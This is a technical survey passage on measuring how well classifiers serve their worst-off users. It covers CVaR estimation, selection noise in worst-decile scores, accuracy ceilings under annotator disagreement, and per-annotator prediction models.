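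Later work has applied the same tools to other quantities. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to the gaps between groups, which is more lenient than using the largest gap. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes a blend of the average and CVaR, so that errors outside the tail still count.

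### Estimating the worst case from noisy losses

So far, we have treated each unit's true average loss as known. In practice an evaluator has to estimate it, which is the main problem Li, Namkoong and Xia solve. They define subpopulations by a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and genetic markers. Almost no two patients share all of these, so the evaluator sees one loss per patient but not μ(Z), the expected loss for people with those attributes.

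Taking the tail of the raw losses would bring back the problem with single items. An alternative is to train a second model to predict the loss from Z, then average its highest predictions. This "plug-in" estimate treats the predictions as if they were correct. It can be too high, because the highest predictions tend to include overestimates, or too low, because the model's predictions may stay too close to the average.

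Li, Namkoong and Xia correct for this in a procedure with two stages, prediction and then estimation:

1. Divide the evaluation data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a model μ̂ to predict the classifier's loss from Z, and find the cut-off above which the highest share α of its predictions lie.
3. On the part set aside, calculate the CVaR of the predicted losses with the threshold formula above.
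4. For everyone there whose prediction is above the cut-off, subtract the predicted loss from the observed loss. Add up these differences, divide by the number of people in the part, and multiply by 1/α. Add the result to the CVaR from step 3.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose the part set aside contains 1,000 people and α is 0.1. The 100 people with the highest predicted error have an average predicted error of 50%, which is the plug-in estimate, but their observed error is 38%. The correction is 10 × (100/1,000) × (−12%) = −12%, which brings the estimate down to 38%. In effect, the predictions are used only to select the worst tenth, whose error is then measured from fresh observations.

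Some error remains because the model may pick the wrong people. Any tenth other than the true worst tenth has an equal or lower average loss, so this error makes the classifier look better than it is. Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the error becomes negligible as the sample grows if the predictions improve fast enough, and they derive a confidence interval whose width shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. The proof assumes that losses are spread smoothly around the cut-off, which is reasonable for thousands of patients but not for 23 annotators.

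The worst-decile mean from the previous section is also a plug-in estimate, because the same test labels determine both who is in the lowest tenth and what they score. When annotators are the units, a simple counterpart of the correction is to use half of each person's test labels to pick the lowest tenth and the other half to score them.

### Choosing α

A tenth is only a convention. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that the classifier must perform well on. For the warfarin data, they wanted good performance for patients aged 50 or over in every racial group. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the patients, so they would set α to 5%. They use the group only to choose α, and the guarantee then covers every group of at least that size.

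The amount of data limits how small α can usefully be. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that, in the worst case, estimating CVaR takes about 1/α times as many independent observations as estimating an average to the same precision. That is ten times as many for the worst tenth and twenty times as many for the worst 5%.

It can be easier to decide what loss is acceptable than to decide which group size matters. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore also define α* as the smallest α for which W(α) is within the acceptable loss, and call it a certificate of robustness. If the highest acceptable error in the ten-user example is 30%, α* is 0.4. Every group of at least four users then has an acceptable average error, but some group of three does not. A classifier with 15.5% error for every user has the same overall average, but its α* is zero because every group is within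 the limit. A lower α* is better, and a value above 0.5 means that some majority of the users has an unacceptable average loss.

An evaluator can find α* by trying different values, since W(α) never rises as α grows. Estimates become unreliable when α* is very small, so a report should give a lower limit, such as "all groups above 5%", rather than claim that the classifier works for everyone. For most readers, α* is probably easier to interpret than a CVaR, but it depends on what loss is considered acceptable.

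### A test on satellite images

Li, Namkoong and Xia tested whether their score helps to choose between real models that look equally good on average. The models classified satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They compared the models on images from 2002–2013 and checked the choice on images from 2016–2018. The units are not people but combinations of attributes such as location, year and cloud cover, in some versions with the true class. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the right class approaches zero.

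In the main comparison, all four models had an accuracy of about 60% on the older images. A DenseNet trained with a penalty meant to make it robust had the lowest average loss, 2.44 against 2.75–2.78 for the others. A model based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had the best worst-case score. It was the better choice, with 56% accuracy on the newer images against 51–53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all the models did worst, it had 38% accuracy and the others had 31–33%.

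They also compared two more standard networks with CLIP models of matching accuracy. W(0.1) is the estimated loss on the worst tenth.

| Model | Accuracy, older images | Average loss, older images | W(0.1), older images | Accuracy, newer images | Average loss, newer images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first version | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
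| CLIP, second version | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

In both pairs, the models' average losses on the older images are too close to tell them apart, but their worst-tenth losses differ by at least 1.6 and correctly predict which model later did better. This is good evidence that the worst-tenth score captures something that averages miss. But a CLIP model wins every comparison, so the results are closer to one success than to several independent ones.

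Part of the gap probably comes from the models' confidence rather than from who gets wrong answers. In the main comparison, Li, Namkoong and Xia raised the CLIP model's average loss from 1.6 to 2.78 by rescaling its confidence, so that it had no advantage on average. If the rescaling made its probabilities flatter, as its narrow range of losses suggests, it also limited how large any single loss could get. DenseNet was often very confident when wrong, which produces a very high cross-entropy loss. The later differences in accuracy, 3 to 5 points in the table, look much less dramatic than the differences in worst-tenth loss. Li, Namkoong and Xia leave a thorough study of right-or-wrong losses to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how well their estimator would work for accuracy.

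## Collecting enough labels per person to trust the score

A person can get a low score because the classifier serves them badly or because their few test items happened to be hard. The lowest tenth of scores includes both kinds of people, so the worst-decile mean is too low on average, even when each person's score is unbiased. This effect, called selection noise, is strongest when people have few test labels.

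To see how large it can get, suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time for every user, so there is no inequality, and each user has n test items.

1. Chance makes the measured accuracies differ. Their standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/n) = √(0.16/n).
2. Unless n is very small, the measured accuracies of many users form roughly a bell curve around 80%.
3. The lowest tenth of a bell curve starts 1.282 standard deviations below the mean. The average within that tenth lies φ(1.282)/0.1 = 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

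This gives

worst-decile mean ≈ 0.80 − 1.755 × √(0.16/n).

The tenth-percentile score has the same formula with 1.282 in place of 1.755, so it suffers less.

| Test items per user | Worst-decile mean | Tenth-percentile score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 69% |
| 42 | 69% | 72% |
| 75 | 72% | 74% |
| 200 | 75% | 76% |
| 500 | 77% | 78% |

The approximation is close even at 20 items, where an exact calculation gives 63.4% and the formula gives 64.3%. It fails with only one item per user, because a fifth of the users then score zero and the worst-decile mean is exactly zero.

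The second row represents a DICES rater, who has about 42 test labels. With that many labels, a classifier that serves everyone equally well would still show an 11-point gap between the average and the worst tenth. The macro-F1 that van der Meer and colleagues report is probably noisier than accuracy, since the F1 of a rare class can depend on two or three items. Averaging over several splits doesn't remove the bias if the evaluator picks a new lowest tenth in each split.

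### When people really do differ

Real inequality makes the bias smaller. Suppose users' true accuracies form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and chance adds noise with standard deviation s. The two sources of spread combine as squares, so the measured worst-decile mean is about

μ − 1.755 × √(τ² + s²),

while the true one is μ − 1.755τ. Take a mean of 80%, a τ of 10 percentage points and 20 test items per user, which makes s about 8.7 points. The true worst-decile mean is 62.5% and the measured one is 56.8%. The bias is just under 6 points, compared with almost 16 when all users are equal. With 75 items it is less than 2 points.

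Subtracting the gap that noise alone would produce from the measured gap overcorrects badly. In the example with 20 items, the measured gap between the average and the worst tenth is 23.2 points and the noise-only gap is 15.7. Subtracting leaves 7.5 points, although the true gap is 17.5. Subtracting the square of the noise-only gap from the square of the measured gap, then taking the square root, gives about 17 points, which is nearly right.

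### Amazon-WILDS

Amazon-WILDS, the product-review dataset in WILDS, is a good example of a benchmark designed to include enough labels per person. The task is to predict a review's star rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. Koh and colleagues kept only reviewers with at least 150 reviews and gave each of the 1,334 test reviewers exactly 75 test reviews. They also removed duplicate reviews by the same person, since copies add no information about how well the model performs for that person. They then compared the tenth-percentile score with the one that chance alone would produce.

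The scores from the first section, 71.9% on average and 53.8% at the tenth percentile, come from standard training, which minimises the average loss. Individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 71.9%, noise alone would have put the tenth percentile at 65.4%, so the inequality is real. The observed tenth percentile is 18.1 points below the average, and the noise-only one is 6.5 points below. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the rule of squares gives a true tenth percentile of about 55%, which means noise accounts for only about one of the 18 points.

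The rest of the gap may not be the model's fault. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that reveal little about the rating they gave, and no model could predict those ratings well. To check, they would have had to train a model on the worst-served reviewers alone, and 75 reviews per person were too few for that.

Later methods have hardly changed the score. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) tested a method that favours training updates that help several reviewers at once. It reached 53.3%, the same as their own run of standard training, which they attribute to the large number of reviewers. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) introduced a data-augmentation method called LISA. It had the best tenth percentile of the methods compared in the paper, but a lower average than standard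 training. The highest result here is 56.4%, which *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reported in October 2025 for a model that also reads 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings.

| Method | Source | Average accuracy | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Koh and colleagues | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Group DRO | Koh and colleagues | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| CORAL | Koh and colleagues | 71.1% | 52.9% |
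| IRM | Koh and colleagues | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| Equal weight for each star rating | Koh and colleagues | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| LISA | leaderboard, quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Standard training, newer language model | *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* | 72.2% | 55.1% |
| The same model with 20 other reviews | *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* | 73.4% | 56.4% |

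Group DRO trains a model to reduce its loss on the reviewers for whom that loss is highest. CORAL and IRM penalise a model for relying on features that behave differently from one reviewer to the next.

These differences are smaller than they look. With 75 reviews each, a reviewer's accuracy can only change in steps of 1.33 points, such as 53.3%, 54.7% and 56.0%. Each published score is an average of a few training runs that each scored one of these values, and the whole table spans little more than three steps. The leaderboard lists LISA at 54.7% with a standard deviation of 0.0, probably because every run got the same value, not because the score is exact. The published standard deviations also leave out the variation from which reviewers happened to be in the test set. With 1,334 reviewers, that adds a standard error of about 0.7 points to any single score.

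The extra reviews raised the tenth percentile by 1.3 points and the average by 1.2, so the gap between them stayed at 17 points. Reading someone's other reviews seems to help reviewers in general.

Comparing the low end of two sets of people is only fair if both have similar numbers of test items per person. Koh and colleagues found a tenth percentile of 57.3% for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data and 53.8% for new reviewers, with 75 reviews per person in each set. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, also found that clients left out of training tend to have a longer tail of low accuracies. Their proposed split tests new clients on all their data but participating clients on only a held-out share, such as 20%. Having fewer test items makes the participating clients' scores noisier, which should lengthen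 their tail, so the longer tail among new clients is probably real. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting percentiles or the variance across clients separately for the two sets.

### More groups, lower minimum

Selection noise affects the minimum more than the worst-decile mean, because the minimum keeps falling as an evaluator adds units. If each group has a true accuracy of 80% and 20 test items, the expected worst-group accuracy is 71% with 4 groups, 63% with 16 and 57% with 64. The worst-decile mean levels off at about 63% as the number of groups grows.

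In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of model. They redrew photographs in 20 visual styles to build image datasets with an adjustable number of groups. A group is one class in one style, such as a bird species in the style "cloud", so K classes and K styles make K² groups. In the training data, each class appears mostly in one style, which can lead a model to recognise the style instead of the class. The styles stand in for attributes such as gender or skin tone.

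If all groups have the same expected accuracy μ and standard deviation σ, the paper gives the expected minimum as

μ − σ × √(2 log K²).

For bell-shaped scores, the formula gives a limit on how far the expected minimum can fall below the mean. With 64 groups, that limit is 2.88 standard deviations, while the expected minimum is actually about 2.34 below the mean. The formula still correctly shows that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows. Mussard and colleagues add that real groups also differ in difficulty, so having more groups raises the chance that one of them is exceptionally hard.

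A noisy minimum is most harmful when developers use it to choose training settings. On the hardest datasets, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for many settings, so it barely distinguished good settings from bad ones. Mussard and colleagues therefore tried choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups on validation data, and compared this with choosing by the accuracy of the single worst group or by overall accuracy. They used the same training method throughout, which discards training images until all groups are equally large. The table shows the chosen models' worst-group accuracy on test data with 64 groups, averaged over ten random selections of classes and styles with five runs each.

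| Dataset | Chosen by plain accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Satellite images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by the three worst groups did better than choosing by the single worst group on five of the six datasets, and the average gain across all six was 4 points. Only the gains on birds and plants are large compared with the standard errors, and without birds the average gain is 2.8 points. With 16 groups, choosing by the three worst did better on only three of the six datasets.

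I think the more striking result is that, with 64 groups, selecting models by plain accuracy led to higher worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets than selecting by worst-group accuracy itself. A developer who cares only about the worst group may therefore do better to select models by a steadier score. The three worst of 64 groups are about the worst 5%, so the results also give some support to averaging over a tail. Mussard and colleagues use the three-group average only to choose settings and still judge the finished models by worst-group accuracy.

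### Checking for noise and getting more test labels

The easiest remedy is a no-inequality baseline, which Koh and colleagues use. For accuracy, the evaluator simulates each person's results by marking each of their test items correct with a probability equal to the overall accuracy, then computes the worst-off score of the simulated people. Repeating this a thousand times shows which scores chance alone can produce.

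For F1 or JS, the evaluator can instead compare the real worst-off score with a baseline computed from shuffled data. If the classifier gives everyone the same prediction for an item, the evaluator can randomly swap labels among the people who labelled that item. Everyone keeps the same items, so the baseline also accounts for some people having harder ones. If the real worst-off score is no lower than the shuffled ones, the data provide no evidence that the classifier serves some people worse. This method requires only computing time, but it doesn't measure how low the true score is.

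More test labels reduce the bias itself. To keep the noise-only gap below d, each person needs about

n = 3.08 × p(1 − p)/d²

test labels, where p is the overall accuracy. At 80% accuracy this is about 200 labels for a gap of 5 points and 1,230 for a gap of 2. These numbers are for the worst case, in which everyone is equal. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 130 labels are enough to bring the bias below one point.

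If only a tenth of the labels go into the test set, 200 test labels per person require buying 2,000, which is expensive. Cross-validation avoids this by using every label as a test label once. The evaluator divides the items into ten parts, trains ten classifiers that each leave out one part, and tests each classifier on the part it left out. A DICES rater would then have about 420 test labels instead of 42, and the noise-only gap at 80% accuracy would shrink from 11 points to 3.4. The evaluator has to combine each person's results from all ten parts before picking the lowest tenth. Cross-validation requires ten training runs, and the resulting score describes the training method more than any one finished classifier.

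### Whom a minimum label count excludes

Many evaluators drop people with few labels. This removes the noisiest scores, but it may also remove the people the worst-off score is meant to identify. In the first example, eight well-served users had 100 items each and the two worst-served had 10 each. A minimum of 20 items would exclude those two and raise the lowest measured accuracy from 40% to 90%.

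When people have little data, the reason is often related to how well the system works for them. Someone poorly served by a product may stop using it, and an annotator who finds the task confusing may quit early. Amazon-WILDS includes only people who wrote at least 150 reviews, so it doesn't measure how well a model would work for occasional reviewers.

An evaluator who sets a minimum should therefore report how many people fall below it and score them together as one extra group. The two excluded users above have 20 items between them and a pooled accuracy of 50%, which would have been enough to signal a problem.

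### Splitting the labels and shrinking the scores

The split-half method from the previous section uses half of each person's test labels to pick the lowest-scoring tenth and the other half to score them. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the result is an unbiased estimate of how well the classifier serves the people picked. But with only half the labels to pick from, the evaluator more often picks the wrong people, which makes the worst-decile mean too high.

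Shrinkage keeps all the labels together and pulls each person's score towards the average, more strongly if the person has few labels:

shrunken score = μ + w × (measured score − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The variance of the measured scores minus the average noise variance gives an estimate of τ². A person with measured accuracy a on n items has an estimated noise variance of a(1 − a)/(n − 1). With a mean accuracy of 80%, a τ of 10 points and 20 labels per person, w is 0.57, so a person with a measured accuracy of 50% gets a shrunken score of 63%.

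This is a sensible best guess for one person, but the shrunken scores as a set are too close together, so the average of the lowest tenth is too high. The table shows the average result each method would give when the true worst-decile mean is 62.5%.

| Test labels per person | Measured directly | Picked on one half, scored on the other | Lowest tenth of shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.8% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
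| 75 | 60.8% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| 500 | 62.2% | 63.0% | 62.7% |

The estimated spread is more useful than the shrunken scores. Putting μ and τ into μ − 1.755τ gives the right answer, 62.5%, if true accuracies form a bell curve. A small cluster of very badly served people would break that assumption. Hierarchical models estimate the distribution and everyone's scores together, and can allow for harder items or differences between groups. They take more work, and with 23 annotators the result would depend heavily on the shape the evaluator assumed for the distribution.

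Shrinkage can also hide real failures for people with few labels. If the classifier fails someone with only five labels, shrinkage moves their score most of the way to the average, and they may drop out of the lowest tenth.

For accuracy, reporting both the direct and split-half scores is probably the best simple option. For any distribution, the direct score is on average no higher than the true worst-decile mean, and the split-half score is on average no lower. There are enough labels if the two scores are close, but when they are 12 points apart, as with 20 labels in the table, no single number is very reliable.

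### Confidence intervals that allow for selection

An ordinary 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is wrong for a person the evaluator picked for having the lowest score. The evaluator can get valid intervals by making them wide enough to cover everyone at once. For the 172 DICES raters, the standard Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with 3.62. At 80% accuracy and 42 labels, the interval is then plus or minus 22 points, which is too wide to be very informative. The split-half score allows a narrower interval because the second half of the labels played no part in picking the people. That interval describes the people picked, who may not be the true worst tenth. With thousands of people, the evaluator can use the debiased CVaR estimate of Li, Namkoong and Xia, which has its own confidence interval.

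The bootstrap recomputes a score on many random resamples of the data. Resampling each person's labels adds more noise to what is already in the data. In the example with 20 labels, the resampled scores would centre on about 52%, further from the true 62.5% than the measured 56.8%. Resampling whole people while keeping each person's labels unchanged avoids the added noise, but the original bias remains. Resampling whole people works better for comparing two classifiers, because the evaluator can score both on the same resampled people, and much of the bias cancels if their accuracies are similar.

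## Finding the best score that disagreement allows

More labels reduce noise, but a classifier that must give everyone the same answer still can't satisfy everyone when people want different ones. Its attainable ceiling is the best worst-off score that any classifier of its kind could reach on the data. A worst-decile accuracy of 45% is poor if the ceiling is 90% but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 50%.

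### One hard label for everyone

Suppose k annotators label the same items, and no two ever give an item the same label. Each prediction then matches at most one annotator's label, so the classifier's accuracies against the k annotators sum to at most 100%, and the lowest can't exceed 1/k. To reach 1/k, the classifier has to match each annotator on exactly 1/k of the items.

The best possible score is higher when people disagree only some of the time. If two annotators disagree on a fraction d of the items they both labeled, a classifier can be right for both of them on the rest, but for only one of them on each disputed item. The lower of their two accuracies is therefore at most 1 − d/2, which is 80% if they disagree on 40% of comments.

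Now take 100 annotators and two classes. 70 annotators always agree with each other, and the other 30 always give the opposite label.

| Classifier | Accuracy for the 70 | Accuracy for the 30 | Average | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gives the majority's answer 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% | 30% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

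Every answer is right for exactly one camp, so the two camps' accuracies sum to 100% and no classifier can give both more than 50%. The coin flip is therefore the maximin choice, even though it ignores the text. Average accuracy falls by 0.4 points for each point the coin flip adds to the worst-decile mean.

The result changes when the dissenters are too few to fill the lowest tenth. If 5 of 100 annotators always dissent and a classifier always gives the majority's answer, the lowest tenth contains five people at 0% and five at 100%. Their mean is 50%, the same as for the coin flip. With fewer than five dissenters, the majority's answer gives the lowest tenth a higher mean than the coin flip does, even though the minimum score is still zero.

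Real annotators rarely form such neat camps, but an evaluator can still calculate the ceiling for accuracy. Let q be the probabilities with which a hypothetical classifier gives each label to each item, and let sⱼ be the expected accuracy for annotator j, which is the average probability it puts on that person's own labels. For n annotators and α = 0.1, the ceiling on the worst-decile mean is

the maximum over q and η of { η − (1/(αn)) × Σⱼ (η − sⱼ)₊ }.

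This is the CVaR formula from earlier, reversed because higher accuracy is better. It is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The calculation uses the test labels themselves, so real classifiers will fall short of the ceiling it gives. The ceiling is also too high when items have few labels. If every item has one label, the ceiling is 100%, even if the annotators would have disagreed about every item.

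Published agreement figures can give a rough ceiling for the average score. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier that gives one answer per post can match at most two of the three labels on those posts, so its accuracy over all labels is at most 51.3% + ⅔ × 48.7%, or about 84%.

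Much of this disagreement doesn't look like carelessness. Workers highlighted the words that justified their label, and Muhumuza and colleagues examined these highlights on posts where the only dispute was between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two workers highlighted substantially overlapping words. They seem to have relied on the same evidence but drawn the line between the two labels differently. With three labels per post, though, nobody can tell whether a particular dissenting label is a considered view or a mistake.

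### Why soft labels don't remove the ceiling

A soft label can give some probability to every camp, so nobody has to score zero. But a person's JS still depends on how much probability their own answer gets. If the classifier puts probability s on the label a person chose, their JS for that item, with logarithms to base 2, is

JS = 1 + ½ [ s log₂ s − (1 + s) log₂(1 + s) ].

This falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at s = 1. For the camps of 70 and 30, it gives these scores, where lower is better:

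| Prediction | JS against the true 70/30 split | JS for a majority annotator | JS for a dissenter | Average over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 70/30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 50/50 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The 70/30 prediction is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how people vote. The 50/50 prediction contains no information about the text, yet its worst-decile JS is better, at 0.31 compared with 0.49 for the 70/30 prediction. No single soft label can do better than 0.31, because any shift towards one camp raises the other camp's JS.

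A developer could exploit this without any new training by flattening every prediction, but that works only if the dissenters disagree with the majority often enough. If the 70/30 split applies to a share d of all items and everyone agrees on the rest, the calibrated classifier gives dissenters a JS of 0.49d, and a constant 50/50 prediction is better for them only if d is above about 63%. Flattening only the predictions on disputed items helps them at any d.

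Averaging JS over all annotators doesn't favour calibration either. In this example, the average is lowest for an overconfident prediction of about 82/18. Average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each annotator's label, is lowest at exactly 70/30.

The same effect explains why worst-decile JS got worse in van der Meer and colleagues' experiments as the classifiers learned the true distribution of labels. They point out that a classifier that predicts the full distribution gives a dissenter's answer only its proportional share of the probability. An early checkpoint with vaguer predictions can therefore have a better worst-decile JS than the finished classifier.

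It probably also accounts for much of the success on DICES of the rule that asks the most unusual annotator, which had the best worst-decile JS. Van der Meer and colleagues sorted conversations into three levels of disagreement and checked whether the labels collected so far showed the same level as the full set. Late in training, the levels matched for 57% to 64% of conversations under the other three rules, but for only 17% under this one, which mostly made disagreement look greater than it was. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to make flatter predictions. If the classifier had learned to predict the worst-served people's views, their F1 should have improved too, but it was 16.9, against 16.7 when the program picked annotators at random.

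### Predicting each person's answer separately

The ceiling exists because the model gives everyone the same answer. A model that also takes the annotator's identity as input can label a comment hateful for one person and not hateful for another, so it could be 100% accurate for both of two groups that disagree.

People's own inconsistency still limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Suppose the 25% rate of self-contradiction that Xu and Jurgens cite applies to a task with two classes, and that the contradictions are random. If each person is equally likely to depart from their usual answer on every item, they give that answer 85% of the time, and no model can predict them better than that. If they instead guess on half the items and are consistent on the rest, the limit is 75%.

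Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared language model. Every label helps to train the shared model, but each head learns only from its own annotator's labels. They tested this on 27,665 social media posts with hate speech labels from 18 annotators, who each labelled about 4,800 posts on average. The model reached an F1 of 63.2 on individual labels, compared with 60.9 for 18 separate models. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 158 for the separate models and 21 for a model with a single head, which gives one answer per post. They didn't score the single-head model against individual labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much better separate heads predict each annotator's labels than a single head does.

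Heads work badly for annotators with few labels. On a second dataset, about emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their heads had no positive examples of that emotion to learn from. Lack of data seems to be a tighter limit than computation. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) repeats a warning that heads are not computationally viable for thousands of annotators, but for two classes, a head of this design has only 1,538 parameters, so 8,000 heads would add about 12 million, roughly a tenth of the size of the language model.

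Annotator embeddings need less data per person. The model learns a list of numbers for each annotator, combines it with its representation of the text, and passes the result to an output layer that all annotators share. The simplest way to combine the two is to add them, as Mokhberian and colleagues do. If the output layer is linear, this raises or lowers a person's scores by the same amount for every text. That suits people who use different thresholds, as the HateXplain workers seem to, but it can't represent two groups who rank the texts in opposite orders.

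Ignatev and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a small network that generates weights for a larger one. It takes an annotator's ID and produces a small set of adjustments to a language model whose weights stay fixed. This design trains 5.6 million parameters, while the embedding model trains about 125 million. The table compares per-annotator F1 for both designs and a model trained on majority labels.

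| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | One answer for everyone | Embeddings | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 334 | 160 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Irony | 74 | 191 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| Toxic tweets | 819 | 14 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 |

The gains over predicting one answer for everyone are at most about 5 points, and on irony the hypernetwork does worse. These figures are averages over all annotators, so they don't show whether the lowest-scoring tenth gained. On the toxic tweets, each person has only three or four test labels, too few for a meaningful individual score.

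### The LeWiDi competition

A language model can also predict a person's answers without parameters specific to that person, if the prompt includes some of their earlier labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that did this in a competition on learning with disagreements. The system predicted each annotator's label, then combined the predictions into a soft label for the item.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* gives results on four datasets. One covers sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, and another covers irony in nine languages. The remaining two have only four annotators each, who judged whether two questions are paraphrases or whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows errors in predicting individual annotators' answers. For sarcasm and paraphrases, the error is the distance from the annotator's rating as a share of the scale, and for the other two datasets it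 is an error rate.

| System | Sarcasm (872 annotators) | Irony (506) | Paraphrases (4) | Inference (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 15.6% | 28.9% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| DeMeVa | 17.2% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| twinhter | 22.8% | 31.9% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| Most frequent label | 23.9% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| Random | 35.2% | 49.9% | 36.7% | 49.7% |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, fine-tuned a language model and gave it as many of the annotator's earlier labels as possible, whereas DeMeVa used ten per annotator. In tests by Opt-ICL's developers, the earlier labels greatly improved the model's predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity did help another team, which fine-tuned a smaller model.

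On the irony data, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label, and its advantage was less than three points. The large gains came on the two datasets with four annotators each, all of whom had labelled every item. On those datasets, the three leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which a deployed classifier would rarely have. The competition ranked systems by average error, so even the winner may have done very badly for some annotators.

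### Who gets worse predictions

Lowmanstone and colleagues tested directly whether people who disagree with others get worse predictions. They used 46 datasets of English texts, rated on an ordered scale or labeled yes or no. They tested 15 algorithms, ranging from simple averages and recommender-system methods to language models with a separate head for each annotator.

They measured each annotator's disagreement by taking, for every text, the share of its other annotators who gave a different rating, and averaging over texts. Sparsity is the share of texts that the person didn't label. For algorithm m, dataset d and annotator a, they then fitted the regression

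Y = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × log test count + error.

Y is the mean squared prediction error divided by the squared range of the scale. The constant α differs for each pair of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares people within the same dataset under the same algorithm. The regression includes the test count because people with few labels also have few test labels. All three predictors are in standard deviations from the dataset's mean.

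| | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

For a yes-or-no task with hard predictions, 0.025 means 2.5 more errors per 100 labels. If disagreement is roughly bell-shaped, the tenth of annotators who disagree most average about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which implies 4.4 more errors per 100. The effect is modest but very consistent, and it remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of algorithms or resampled the families of datasets.

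Part of the effect may come from unreliable labels, because the disagreement measure treats people who click at random the same as people who consistently hold unpopular views. No model can predict random clicks, but a model can perfectly predict someone who always gives the opposite of the majority's answer if it has this information about them. The result therefore doesn't show that unpopular views are inherently harder to predict.

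The finding on sparsity is more surprising, since one would expect a model to do better for people it has more data on. The narrow confidence interval makes a large average penalty unlikely. But the regression gives more weight to people with many test labels, so it is weaker evidence about those with only a handful. Every annotator had at least one training label, so the result doesn't apply to new users. Nobody removed labels experimentally, so people who label less may be easier to predict for other reasons.

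### What per-annotator models need in deployment

A per-annotator model needs data on who is using it and what that person thinks. A few labels may be enough if the developer chooses the items well. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that a model given a small number of labels on highly controversial texts can beat a general model by a significant margin.

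New users have no labels, and the hypernetwork can't make predictions for an unknown ID. The LeWiDi competition didn't test this case, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. Ignatev and colleagues suggest falling back on the original language model or borrowing the perspective of the most similar known annotator. The first option gives all new users the same answer, so the one-answer ceiling applies to them again. An evaluator should therefore score new and known users separately. The hypernetwork is also slow, processing about one batch every four seconds, compared with four batches per second for an ordinary classifier.

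Some systems must give everyone the same answer, however much they know about each person. A forum that removes a hateful comment, for example, removes it for everyone. To test combining individual predictions into one decision, Muhumuza and colleagues trained a head for each of 106 HateXplain workers and averaged the heads' probabilities. On posts where the workers had agreed, the combined answer matched the majority label 82.6% of the time, compared with 80.1% for a classifier trained on majority labels. On the other posts, it matched the majority label less often than that classifier did (54.5% compared with 57.9%), and it matched a minority label 31% of the time, hardly more than the classifier's 29%.

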